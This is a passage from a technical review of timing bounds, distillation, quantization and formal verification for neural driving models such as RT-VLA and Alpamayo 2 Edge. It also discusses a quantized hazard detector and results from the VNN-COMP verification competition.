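- A circuit between the cores and the memory gives each core a third of the bandwidth in every short period and holds back any further requests until the next one.

These rules make it possible to calculate the longest response time for each network. The most urgent network on a core waits for at most one piece of a less urgent network and then runs without interruption. Suppose SqueezeNet, which takes up to 51.7 ms, shares a core with the less urgent ResNet-50, which takes up to 285.6 ms. If ResNet-50 runs in one piece, SqueezeNet may need 337 ms to finish. Splitting ResNet-50 into three pieces reduces this to 261 ms. The gain is modest because the middle piece takes up to 209 ms. Splitting also adds work,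 and the worst-case times of the three pieces add up to 302 ms.

The response-time formulas are proven, but they rely on measured execution times. AMD's processor design is closed, and AMD provides no tool for static timing analysis. Aromolo and colleagues therefore ran each network 10,000 times while traffic generators, which replaced the other two cores, flooded the memory with requests. This is a much better test than timing an idle system, because it creates the contention that the bound has to cover. If an untested state is slower than any they measured, the calculated response times are too short.

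Model size is the larger obstacle for driving. The six networks they tested range from 1.7 to 27 megabytes. The language part of Alpamayo 1 would take up 4.1 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, about 150 times the size of the largest network tested.

### Small networks with almost constant timing

The fusion networks show that a small, fixed network can have steady execution times. The control system must respond within a fixed period, as short as one millisecond for some tasks. Chen and colleagues ran each network alone for 20 seconds with real-time priority, and none missed a deadline. The table shows five of the eleven networks, each on whichever was faster, one CPU core or an A100.

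| Task of the network | Parameters | Deadline | Hardware | 99% of responses within | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bursts at the plasma's edge | 3,000 | 1 ms | CPU core | 0.0036 ms | 0.0053 ms |
| Modelling microwave heating | 186,000 | 1 ms | CPU core | 0.013 ms | 0.017 ms |
| Predicting a particle detector's image | 1.4 million | 4 ms | A100 | 0.082 ms | 0.117 ms |
| Estimating ion temperature and rotation | 5.1 million | 5 ms | A100 | 2.01 ms | 2.07 ms |
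| Finding patterns in spectrograms | 7.8 million | 10 ms | A100 | 2.69 ms | 2.70 ms |

The slowest times exclude the first 20 milliseconds of each run, when the hardware is still starting from idle. A car would need to warm up its model before relying on figures like these.

The smallest network takes up about 12 kilobytes, so it fits easily in a CPU core's cache and hardly uses main memory. One CPU core was faster than the A100 for seven of the nine networks that could run on both. For such small networks, sending data to a GPU and starting the kernels takes longer than the arithmetic.

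The variation returned when all the networks ran together on the A100. Of the responses due every millisecond, 8.8% were late because the small networks' kernels waited behind the largest network's kernels. Setting priorities for the GPU's queues did not prevent this. Chen and colleagues met every deadline on the GPU only after they merged each group of networks that run at the same rate into a single program. The merged program for the fastest group took 0.82 ms of each 1 ms period, although its smallest network alone needs less than 0.03 ms on the same GPU.

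Even Alpamayo 2 Edge has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest fusion network. These results therefore show that a small network doing a simple job in the car can achieve near-constant timing, but not that a VLA can.

### What 300 runs can support

If static analysis is unavailable, the deadline or time budget has to come from measurement. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) took this approach in *Agentic Driving Coach*, where a language model watches a simulated learner driver, gives instructions and, if necessary, brakes. They timed 300 runs of each of three sizes of Llama 3 on a workstation GPU, with output capped at 30 tokens. The slowest run took 186 ms for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion. They called these times worst-case latencies and used them as deadlines.

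The slowest of 300 runs is a weak bound on execution time. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of future runs could exceed it, at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that would be up to 360 late answers an hour. The expected number is about 120 an hour, because if all runs are equally likely to be the slowest, the next one has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding the previous 300. More runs lower the 95% limit proportionally, to about 11 late answers an hour for the 10,000 runs in the FPGA test and about two for 50,000 runs.

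These figures assume that the runs are independent and that conditions on the road match those in the test. For the driving coach, conditions changed between the test and the simulated drives, where the models missed some deadlines. Prahlad and colleagues give three likely reasons: the rest of the program competed with the model, requests arrived every 100 ms, and answers took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing. Under these conditions, answers could be late even without a run that would have been unusually slow in the test. All three slowest times exceeded 100 ms, so a new request could arrive before the model had finished the last one.

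The 1-billion-parameter version was the fastest, but it gave such poor instructions that the simulated car failed to stop at a stop sign.

Execution times are also not independent from run to run. In Kang's tests on Jetson boards, the chance that a run was late reached 0.74 when the previous run was late, compared with about 0.001 if the runs had been independent. Engineers who time 300 runs in a row may therefore see only a long stretch without late runs and learn much less than the 3/n rule implies. Kang restarted the whole test several times and treated each restart as a single observation, which is sound but leaves far fewer observations to calculate with.

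Clusters of late runs are also more dangerous than isolated ones. If one output is late, a car can usually follow its previous plan for another tenth of a second. The longest cluster Kang reports had 16 late runs in a row. At ten planning cycles a second, the car would go 1.6 seconds without an on-time plan, nearly three times the 0.58 seconds available for the whole reaction in the worked example.

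## What distillation and quantization preserve and what they lose

Developers usually check a distilled or quantized driving model by comparing its average scores with the original model's, and these often barely change. But the average can stay the same while the model gets much worse in a few dangerous scenes, and neither technique limits how much the small model's output can differ from the large model's in any particular scene.

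### What the student copies

In distillation, developers run a teacher and a student on the same scenes, measure the difference between them (the loss), and adjust the student's parameters to reduce it. The student can copy the teacher's trajectories, the internal features used to produce them, or the teacher's reasoning text.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RT-VLA*, trained a student to copy all of these. Their teacher was SimLingo, a VLA that drives in simulation using a front camera, the car's speed and target points along the route. Its language part has half a billion parameters. The student has a different, more efficient vision encoder and lighter language modules. Its driving loss is a weighted sum,

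L = λ₁·L_recorded + λ₂·L_vision + λ₃·L_query + λ₄·L_waypoint,

where the weights λ set how much each part counts.

- L_recorded is the average squared distance between the student's waypoints and those in the training data.
- L_vision is the average squared difference between the image features of the two models.
- L_query does the same for the features that each model uses to plan its path.
- L_waypoint is the average absolute difference between the student's waypoints and the teacher's.

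The student learns to write text in a second stage, while its driving part stays fixed. At each position in a sentence, the teacher assigns a probability P(w) to every possible token w. The student learns to match these probabilities by reducing

Σ P(w)·log(P(w)/Q(w)),

where Q(w) is the student's own probability. This sum, called the KL divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Huang and colleagues average it over all the positions in the text. They then repeat the exercise on sentences that the student wrote itself, because in use it will have to continue from its own words, including its mistakes.

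DiMA, a training method from 2025, trains a planner with no language component alongside a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the two share a scene encoder. During training, the language model answers questions about the road, fills in hidden parts of a bird's-eye view and predicts how the car should respond when the training software adds or removes a vehicle. These tasks shape the shared features, and a KL term pulls the planner's own features towards those of the language model. The planner can then drive without the language model at run time.

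On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, DiMA cut one planner's average trajectory error from 0.91 to 0.57 metres. The share of planned paths that collided with something at the three-second mark fell from 0.83% to 0.16%. The improved planner also trained for 30 extra passes through the data, so the language model may not account for the whole gain.

### Where RT-VLA's speed comes from

Huang and colleagues tested RT-VLA on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Another language model graded the commentary. The times are averages on an A100.

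| Model | Driving score | Time per frame | Commentary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, with language | 85.07 | 1,544 ms | 51.8 |
| SimLingo-BASE, no language | 85.94 | 41 ms | – |
| RT-VLA, with language | 85.19 | 196 ms | 50.9 |
| RT-VLA, language switched off | 85.19 | 34.5 ms | – |

RT-VLA is 44.8 times faster than its teacher, SimLingo, when only SimLingo generates text, and 7.9 times faster when both do. Most of the 44.8-fold gain comes from leaving out language, because SimLingo-BASE, the language-free model from which SimLingo was developed, is already 37.6 times faster than SimLingo, and RT-VLA is only 1.2 times faster than SimLingo-BASE. The 7.9-fold gain is a better measure of what the smaller network achieves, since both models generate text.

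RT-VLA chooses its path without using its language branch. After a crash, investigators can run the logged images through that branch offline to get an explanation. In one example, the comments describe a car that follows the vehicle ahead, slows down and fails to stop in time. Such comments are useful for sorting failures, but because the language branch had no influence on the path, they can describe the crash correctly without identifying why the driving branch braked too late.

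The driving scores also don't seem to reflect the harm that latency causes. A car at 20 m/s travels 31 metres in the time SimLingo needs to process one frame, yet SimLingo scores about as well as models roughly 40 times faster, probably because the simulator waits for each output before it moves the traffic. Huang and colleagues describe a parking exit in which RT-VLA reached a certain stage after 1.5 seconds and SimLingo only after 27.5, a delay they attribute to the teacher's latency. But SimLingo would have been very unlikely to score 85 if latency had affected every route this way.

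Distillation clearly helped RT-VLA, since the same network scored only 34.05 when Huang and colleagues trained it without the teacher. But they warn that RT-VLA still has collisions and may inherit systematic errors from SimLingo, because nothing in its training explicitly enforces safety. If SimLingo makes errors at a type of junction, the distillation terms reward RT-VLA for making the same errors.

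### Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA built Alpamayo 2 Edge by adding an action expert to the reasoning part of Cosmos 3 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model. After initial training, the model drove in simulation and learned from rewards based on the results. NVIDIA reports that this closed-loop training improved the model's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it.

NVIDIA also had to preserve the quality of the reasoning as the model shrank, so it developed AlpaJudge, a grading model that scores reasoning traces, helps select training examples and supplies rewards. *英伟达博客发声* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that Alpamayo 2 Super generated reasoning labels for the training clips and that NVIDIA then trained the Edge model by offline distillation. The public dataset has about 115,000 hours of multi-camera video and 3.7 million reasoning labels.

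Labels like these limit how reliable a student trained on them can be. When NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super's labels with expert annotations on 8,000 clips, the similarity score was 0.652. Grading can also be unreliable. In an experiment on Alpamayo 2 Super that 雷峰网 describes, training with a baseline reward raised the automatic score by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge, a calibrated judge, as the reward, the gains were 10.2% and 11.4% respectively. The baseline result shows the risk of checking a compressed model with a single automatic score.

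Alpamayo 2 Edge skips the reasoning trace in routine driving. The language part outputs a marker for a normal situation and stops, and the action expert then produces a trajectory as usual. Like AutoVLA's two modes, this reduces average latency but not worst-case latency. NVIDIA has not described a separate component that classifies scenes as routine, so a network that fails to detect a hazard may also skip the reasoning for it.

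On DRIVE AGX Thor, the model takes 0.16 to 0.19 seconds from camera images to trajectory. This is much faster than the 0.94 seconds FlashDrive needed for a 10-billion-parameter model on the related Jetson board. It also fits the worked example's budget of 0.19 seconds per run, but the range is only a measurement, and its upper end uses the entire budget.

In 875 simulated scenes, with three attempts at each, the model averaged about 15 kilometres between events in which it left the road or caused an accident. At 50 km/h, that would be one event about every 18 minutes. NVIDIA's deployment process converts the model to 8-bit numbers, so developers would need to repeat any earlier driving tests on the converted version.

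### A small model without a teacher

A small driving model can perform well without learning from a larger one. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. The network outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim. It learned by imitating recorded human driving, without distillation or closed-loop training. KE:SAI trained it in less than a day on eight data-centre GPUs, using about 1,800 hours of public data. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of its own data for Alpamayo 1.

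RT-VLA's student scored only 34 without a teacher, but this result suggests that a well-designed training process can supply much of what a teacher does. KE:SAI's network writes no reasoning trace and uses only the front camera, so it does not replace everything a VLA offers. But for a developer who mainly needs a trajectory quickly, it is a serious alternative to compressing a model with billions of parameters.

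KE:SAI also explains how a network can get good average results by learning shortcuts. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict future speed quite accurately by assuming that the car will keep going as it is. Such a network brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network can also learn to steer towards the target points that mark the route, even when one lies off the road.

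KE:SAI therefore withholds both inputs at first. The network learns to interpret the images, then learns to drive with its speed as an extra input, and receives target points only at the end. In that last stage, the training software removes each of the three points with 91% probability. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples, so the network still has to use the images.

### Why a small average gap gives no bound

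A student can only inherit a guarantee that its teacher has. Suppose a teacher's path always stayed at least m metres from every obstacle, and the student's path always stayed within ε metres of the teacher's. The student's path would then always stay at least m − ε metres from every obstacle. With m = 1 and ε = 0.2, that is at least 0.8 metres.

No one has proved the first condition for SimLingo or any Alpamayo model. The second fails too, because the loss is an average over training examples. Let g(x) be the largest distance between the two models' paths in scene x. Since distances cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

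P(g ≥ c) ≤ (average of g)/c.

If the average gap between a student's output and its teacher's is 0.1 metres, the gap can still be 1 metre or more in up to 10% of scenes. A student reaches this limit if it matches its teacher exactly in 90% of scenes and is 1 metre off in the rest. At ten planning cycles a second, it would be 1 metre off once a second on average.

A squared loss punishes large gaps more heavily. For the same c,

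P(g ≥ c) ≤ (average of g²)/c².

If the average squared gap is 0.01 square metres (a typical gap of 0.1 metres), at most 1% of scenes can have a gap of 1 metre or more, but at ten scenes per second that still allows one every ten seconds.

The error can be even larger in rare scenes, which are the main reason for putting a large model in a car. If a type of scene makes up a share p of the data, the average gap within that type can be as large as the overall average divided by p. With an overall average of 0.1 metres and a type of scene that appears once in 1,000 examples, the limit is 100 metres, which is too loose to be useful for a planned path.

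The loss also doesn't depend on where the student deviates from the teacher. A path half a metre to the left of the teacher's is harmless on an empty road and may be fatal beside a cyclist, but it adds the same amount to the loss in either case.

The path with the lowest loss can be dangerous. KE:SAI points out that a network trained to minimise an average error will average between several correct answers, so at a fork it may steer between the lanes. If drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left half the time and 1.5 metres to the right the other half, the path with the lowest squared loss runs straight into the obstacle. With an absolute loss, every position between the two safe paths has the same loss as the safe paths, so training does not favour them over the middle.

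A distilled model faces this averaging problem if its teacher gives different trajectories for the same images, as Alpamayo can. The problem can also arise when the student's weaker vision encoder cannot distinguish two scenes in which the teacher chose different sides. KE:SAI instead uses a diffusion planner, which can learn both paths and select one. This fixes the averaging but does not guarantee that the selected path is clear.

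Engineers can obtain a statistical bound by comparing teacher and student on new scenes. If their outputs differed by less than 1 metre in all of 30,000 independent scenes, the 3/n rule would put the rate of larger gaps below 1 in 10,000. This would be valuable evidence about the compression, but it would not reveal errors that the student shares with the teacher.

### Proving that two networks agree

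To rule out large gaps altogether, engineers would need a uniform bound. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, writes the condition for a network f and its compressed version f′ as

|f(x) − f′(x)| < ε for every x in the input space.

Calculating the range of possible outputs of each network and comparing the two ranges loses too much information about how the outputs differ. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 1.93 and its quantized copy multiplies by 1.9. If the input lies between 0 and 10, the outputs lie between 0 and 19.3 for the original and between 0 and 19 for the copy. The difference is always 0.03 times the input, so it lies between 0 and 0.3. The ranges alone show only that it lies between −19 and 19.3, and they could not prove that even two identical neurons always give the same output.

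*ReluDiff* (2020) avoids this by tracking the difference itself from neuron to neuron. It works on networks built with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a neuron's input changes by δ, its output changes by δ if the input is positive before and after, by zero if it is negative before and after, and by an amount between zero and δ otherwise. The tool computes a range guaranteed to contain the change at each layer, up to the output.

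If the resulting range is too wide, *ReluDiff* splits the set of inputs and repeats the calculation on each part. It chooses which input to split by comparing the two networks' gradients, which show how strongly each output responds to each input. In one small example, the first pass proved that the difference between the two networks' outputs stays within −0.53 to 6.81.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) calculates narrower ranges by approximating more finely how ReLU changes the difference. DiffRNN, also in the survey, extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step and often multiply internal signals together. *ReluDiff* cannot handle those products, so DiffRNN needs a separate solver for them.

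These tools establish a uniform bound where they apply, but they are far from applying to a driving model. They require the two networks to have a similar structure, so that each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. A quantized copy meets this condition, but RT-VLA does not, because its vision encoder differs from SimLingo's. Two further obstacles are that the language part of a VLA multiplies internal signals when it compares tokens, and that it has billions of parameters.

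Even for quantization, a worst-case calculation gives a bound too large to be useful. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. If all the rounding errors push in the same direction, the sum changes by about 20. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.2. Later layers can amplify either change. A quantized model usually works well because the errors cancel, but a proof also has to cover inputs for which they don't.

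When a model generates text, rounding can also change which of two almost equally probable tokens it outputs. If its answer is a single word, "Normal" or "Anomaly", this can reverse the answer.

### A hazard detector at three levels of precision

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested how quantization affects this kind of answer. They propose a VLM that checks the road once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software. If it detects something the driving software cannot interpret, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck, it hands control to a fail-safe system. They used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for robots and vehicles.

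In the video test, the model judged 246 five-second windows, of which 66 contained a hazard and 180 were normal. The windows came from 224 hazard-perception clips made for the UK driving theory test. The model received five frames from each window and could write at most three tokens. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, INT8 in 8 and NF4 in 4. Recall is the share of hazards the model found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

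| Measure | BF16 | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found, of 66 | 51 | 50 | 7 |
| False alarms, of 180 normal windows | 84 | 81 | 18 |
| Recall | 77.3% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Precision | 37.8% | 38.2% | 28.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 59.8% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Latency | 485 ms | 787 ms | 436 ms |

Quantizing the detector to 4 bits (NF4) raised its overall accuracy by nine percentage points, even though it missed 59 of 66 hazards. Accuracy rose because most windows were normal and the NF4 version labeled nearly every window "Normal". Labeling every window "Normal" would have scored 73.2%, higher than all three versions, without detecting any hazards. A developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the NF4 version.

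The NF4 version had shown no sign of this problem on still images. Runwal and colleagues tested both versions on 2,162 photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, and NF4 found 47.0% of the damaged roads while INT8 found 45.1%. The prompt affected recall far more than the number of bits did. With a shortened version of the detailed instructions, recall fell to 5.7% for NF4 and 12.5% for INT8, and with the shortest prompt neither version produced a readable answer.

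The video test used different images, a different prompt and a stricter output limit, so it does not isolate the cause of the collapse. But it shows that a quantized model can pass one test and fail badly on a related task. Runwal and colleagues conclude that developers must not use NF4 for video in this role, which is a sensible rule for their system whatever the cause.

Using fewer bits did not reliably save time either. INT8 took 62% longer than BF16. Runwal and colleagues explain that the GPU handles 16-bit arithmetic at close to its full speed, while INT8 adds work to rescale and convert the numbers. With such short inputs, that extra work took more time than the simpler arithmetic saved.

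According to the paper's abstract, inference takes about 500 ms, some 50 times faster than the original program, because of a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and a faster way of computing attention. However, the results tables cover only NF4, INT8 and BF16. In the video test, the time closest to 500 ms is 485 ms for BF16, which uses no 4-bit weights. Since the slow original also used 16-bit numbers, most of the speed-up must have come from something other than quantization. The tables also don't show whether NVFP4 would lose as much recall as NF4.

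Runwal and colleagues then carried out a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and set their own targets for the observer:

| Hazard | Integrity level | Target or rule | BF16 on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm triggers the fail-safe system | B | Precision of at least 80% | 37.8% |
| Observer misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90%, plus redundant detection | 77.3% |
| Answer arrives too late | B | At most 1 second, with a watchdog | 0.485 s |
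| NF4 silently loses recall on video | D | No NF4 for video | Complies |

The paper states that the observer's recall is about 13 percentage points below the target and that the observer must not be the only safety layer. If the 66 hazards are a representative sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true recall is roughly 66% to 86%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also state that the observer meets the precision target, citing a precision of 82.8%. That figure comes from tests on still images using NF4, the format they prohibit for video. It is weak evidence even for still images, because 79% of the photographs showed damaged roads, so flagging every photograph would have given a precision of 79%. On video, the BF16 version raised false alarms in nearly half of the normal windows.

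Runwal and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by acting only after several detections in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring three detections would cut the false-alarm rate from 47% to about 10%, but recall would fall from 77% to 46%. The two extra checks would also take one to two seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 to 40 metres. Runwal and colleagues also plan to retrain the model on several thousand labelled frames, combine its confidence across frames and adjust the alarm threshold. Adjusting the threshold alone generally trades recall for precision or the reverse, so improving both requires a change that helps the model distinguish hazards from normal scenes.

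## What formal verification can prove about a neural network

Formal verification proves that a network has a given property for every input in a stated set. It can therefore rule out missed hazards across that set, whereas testing shows only how many hazards the network missed in the scenes tested. The tools are improving quickly, and in 2026 four of them proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For networks of that size, however, the proofs cover only small changes to individual images, which is far from proving that a car will avoid a pedestrian.

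### A network small enough to verify by hand

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network f satisfies a property φ on a set of inputs X, meaning that φ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. It can prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in X that violates it) or stop without an answer. A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

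Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 0.35.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Here x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 0.2, so y is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too high to prove the property, since the true maximum is 0.2. The method overestimates the maximum because it adds the largest values of the two neurons, which cannot occur together. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and the second only when x₂ is 0.6.

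Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and calculates a bound for each. If x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the first neuron can reach 0.2 but the second can reach only 0.1. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6, these limits swap. In both halves y is at most 0.3, which proves the property. Dividing the range of x₂ into k equal parts gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.2/k, so proving that y stays below 0.22 takes more than ten parts.

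Cutting up the inputs works well when there are few of them. An image has thousands, and halving the range of each of n inputs makes 2ⁿ parts. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the neurons. A ReLU neuron is undecided if its input can be positive for some x in X and negative for others. Once the verifier assumes one sign, the neuron becomes a simple linear formula. The example has two undecided neurons and so four cases:

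- If both inputs are positive, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2.
- If only the first is positive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2.
- If only the second is positive, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 0.2.
- If neither is positive, y = 0.

These four calculations establish the exact maximum. But each further undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by discarding a whole group of cases as soon as one bound covers them all, but it cannot always do so. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Engineers can translate any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a ReLU network,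 so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. A complete verifier may still take exponentially long in the worst case.

### Keeping track of the inputs

Better bounds reduce the number of cases. CROWN, a widely used method, replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it, then expresses the output in terms of the original inputs. For a neuron whose input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two neurons in the example gives

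y ≤ x₁ − 0.3.

The terms in x₂ have cancelled, so y is at most 0.3 without any splitting.

α-CROWN improves on this by adjusting the slopes of the lines until the bound is as tight as possible. β-CROWN adds the assumptions about neuron signs to the same calculation, which lets a graphics processor bound thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both with branch and bound.

Losing the link to the inputs loosens the bounds much more in deep networks. To divide the work between two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with plain intervals. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six. They were still correct, but too wide to prove almost anything.

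### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 benchmarks in the main track, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 24, with 3,373 problems. Most tools ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and most benchmarks had a total time limit of six hours or less.

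α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks. Where the limits varied or the report lists only a total, the time is an average.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
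|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice across a range of encounters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all pixels | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
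| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same class after changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in every pixel value | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Right class for every point in a region around reworded sentences | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |

When researchers first checked the properties in the aircraft benchmark, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now checks most of these properties in a few seconds. The aircraft proofs are also the most useful in the table. The networks have only five inputs, which describe the encounter with another aircraft, so a single proof covers a whole range of physical situations.

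The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to driving and has the worst results. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but small pixel changes could still alter the answer. Results were better for object detection. On a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector with 52-by-52-pixel images, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still identify the object after small changes to the image.

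The tools can solve many verification problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. In one benchmark of 100 of the logic puzzles translated into networks, with up to 100 variables each, four tools solved them all. The theorem rules out guaranteeing fast verification for every network, but the networks that engineers want to verify may be easier than the worst case.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 83.5% of small test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For a version trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems showing that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate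 a wide range of functions, but the known construction is likely to produce exponentially large networks.

A proof also depends on the verifier's code being correct. In the main track, the organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and 58 of nnenum's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and Vibecheck had none. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A car maker would need something similar before relying on a tool's answer in a safety case.

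### Why attention loosens the bounds

The vision transformers in the competition have fewer than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result may be unreliable, because the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples, leaving few that could reveal a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

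The main difficulty is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The network computes a query for the token it is updating, and a key and a value for every token it draws on. It then calculates

score sⱼ = q·kⱼ, weight aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sₗ), output = Σ aⱼ·vⱼ.

The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. While an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed parameters, attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

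Bounds can lose information at both multiplications. If a query equals x and a key equals −x, with x between −1 and 1, their product is −x², which is never above zero. But a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow for a product of 1. In the other multiplication, if two tokens both have the value 10 and their weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is exactly 10 because the weights add up to 1. Separate bounds on the weights would allow anything from 8 to 12.

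*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the obstacle to tight bounds is the product of query and key, although researchers have mostly blamed softmax. A program can efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head (one copy of the mechanism) if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query varies too. In a compatible result, *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest possible bound on softmax that uses only the range of each score, so any further improvement has to come from tracking how the scores and values vary together.

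Ataei's method does this, and its error shrinks with the square of the size of the input change. In tests on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. However, each proof covers only changes to one head's own inputs and does not extend to the whole model's answer.

Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds on a two-layer transformer's output that were 2,767 units wide for the largest input changes. Adding known constraints, such as the weights summing to 1, narrowed them to 8.9. The constraints were not enough for a four-layer transformer, where passing bounds from one layer to the next proved which token receives the most attention in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and in none at the fourth.

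Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers with one linear formula and add a term for the approximation error. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they report certifying the most-attended token in 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

They present these certificates as sound, but for deeper layers they estimate the error term by sampling inputs near the original, measuring the error and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On the four-layer transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the error bound they could prove. By the standards used here, the results for deeper layers are therefore careful measurements, not proofs. The input changes are also tiny, at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word.

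Models that generate text add another difficulty because each new token becomes an input for the next step. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) avoids this difficulty by verifying only encoders, the kind of transformer used to classify text. A proof about a VLA would have to cover every reasoning trace the model could write. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible traces of 16 tokens.

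*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification needs a structured set of texts, such as one defined by a grammar, because no verifier can check every sequence up to a given length. Alpamayo's fixed trace structure could help. If the model wrote only its decisions, with at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight lateral decisions, a verifier would have 72 combinations to consider, though it would still have to bound the network's output for each.

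### How far a driving model is from these proofs

Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's smallest driving model, has 2 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG16 and about 26,000 times as many as the larger vision transformers in the competition.

A network's architecture is a bigger barrier to verification than its number of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated CROWN bounds for a network with just over a billion parameters, using 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card or 13.5 on each of two. But that network had only one hidden layer and no attention. A VLA passes its inputs through many attention layers, and each one can widen the bounds.

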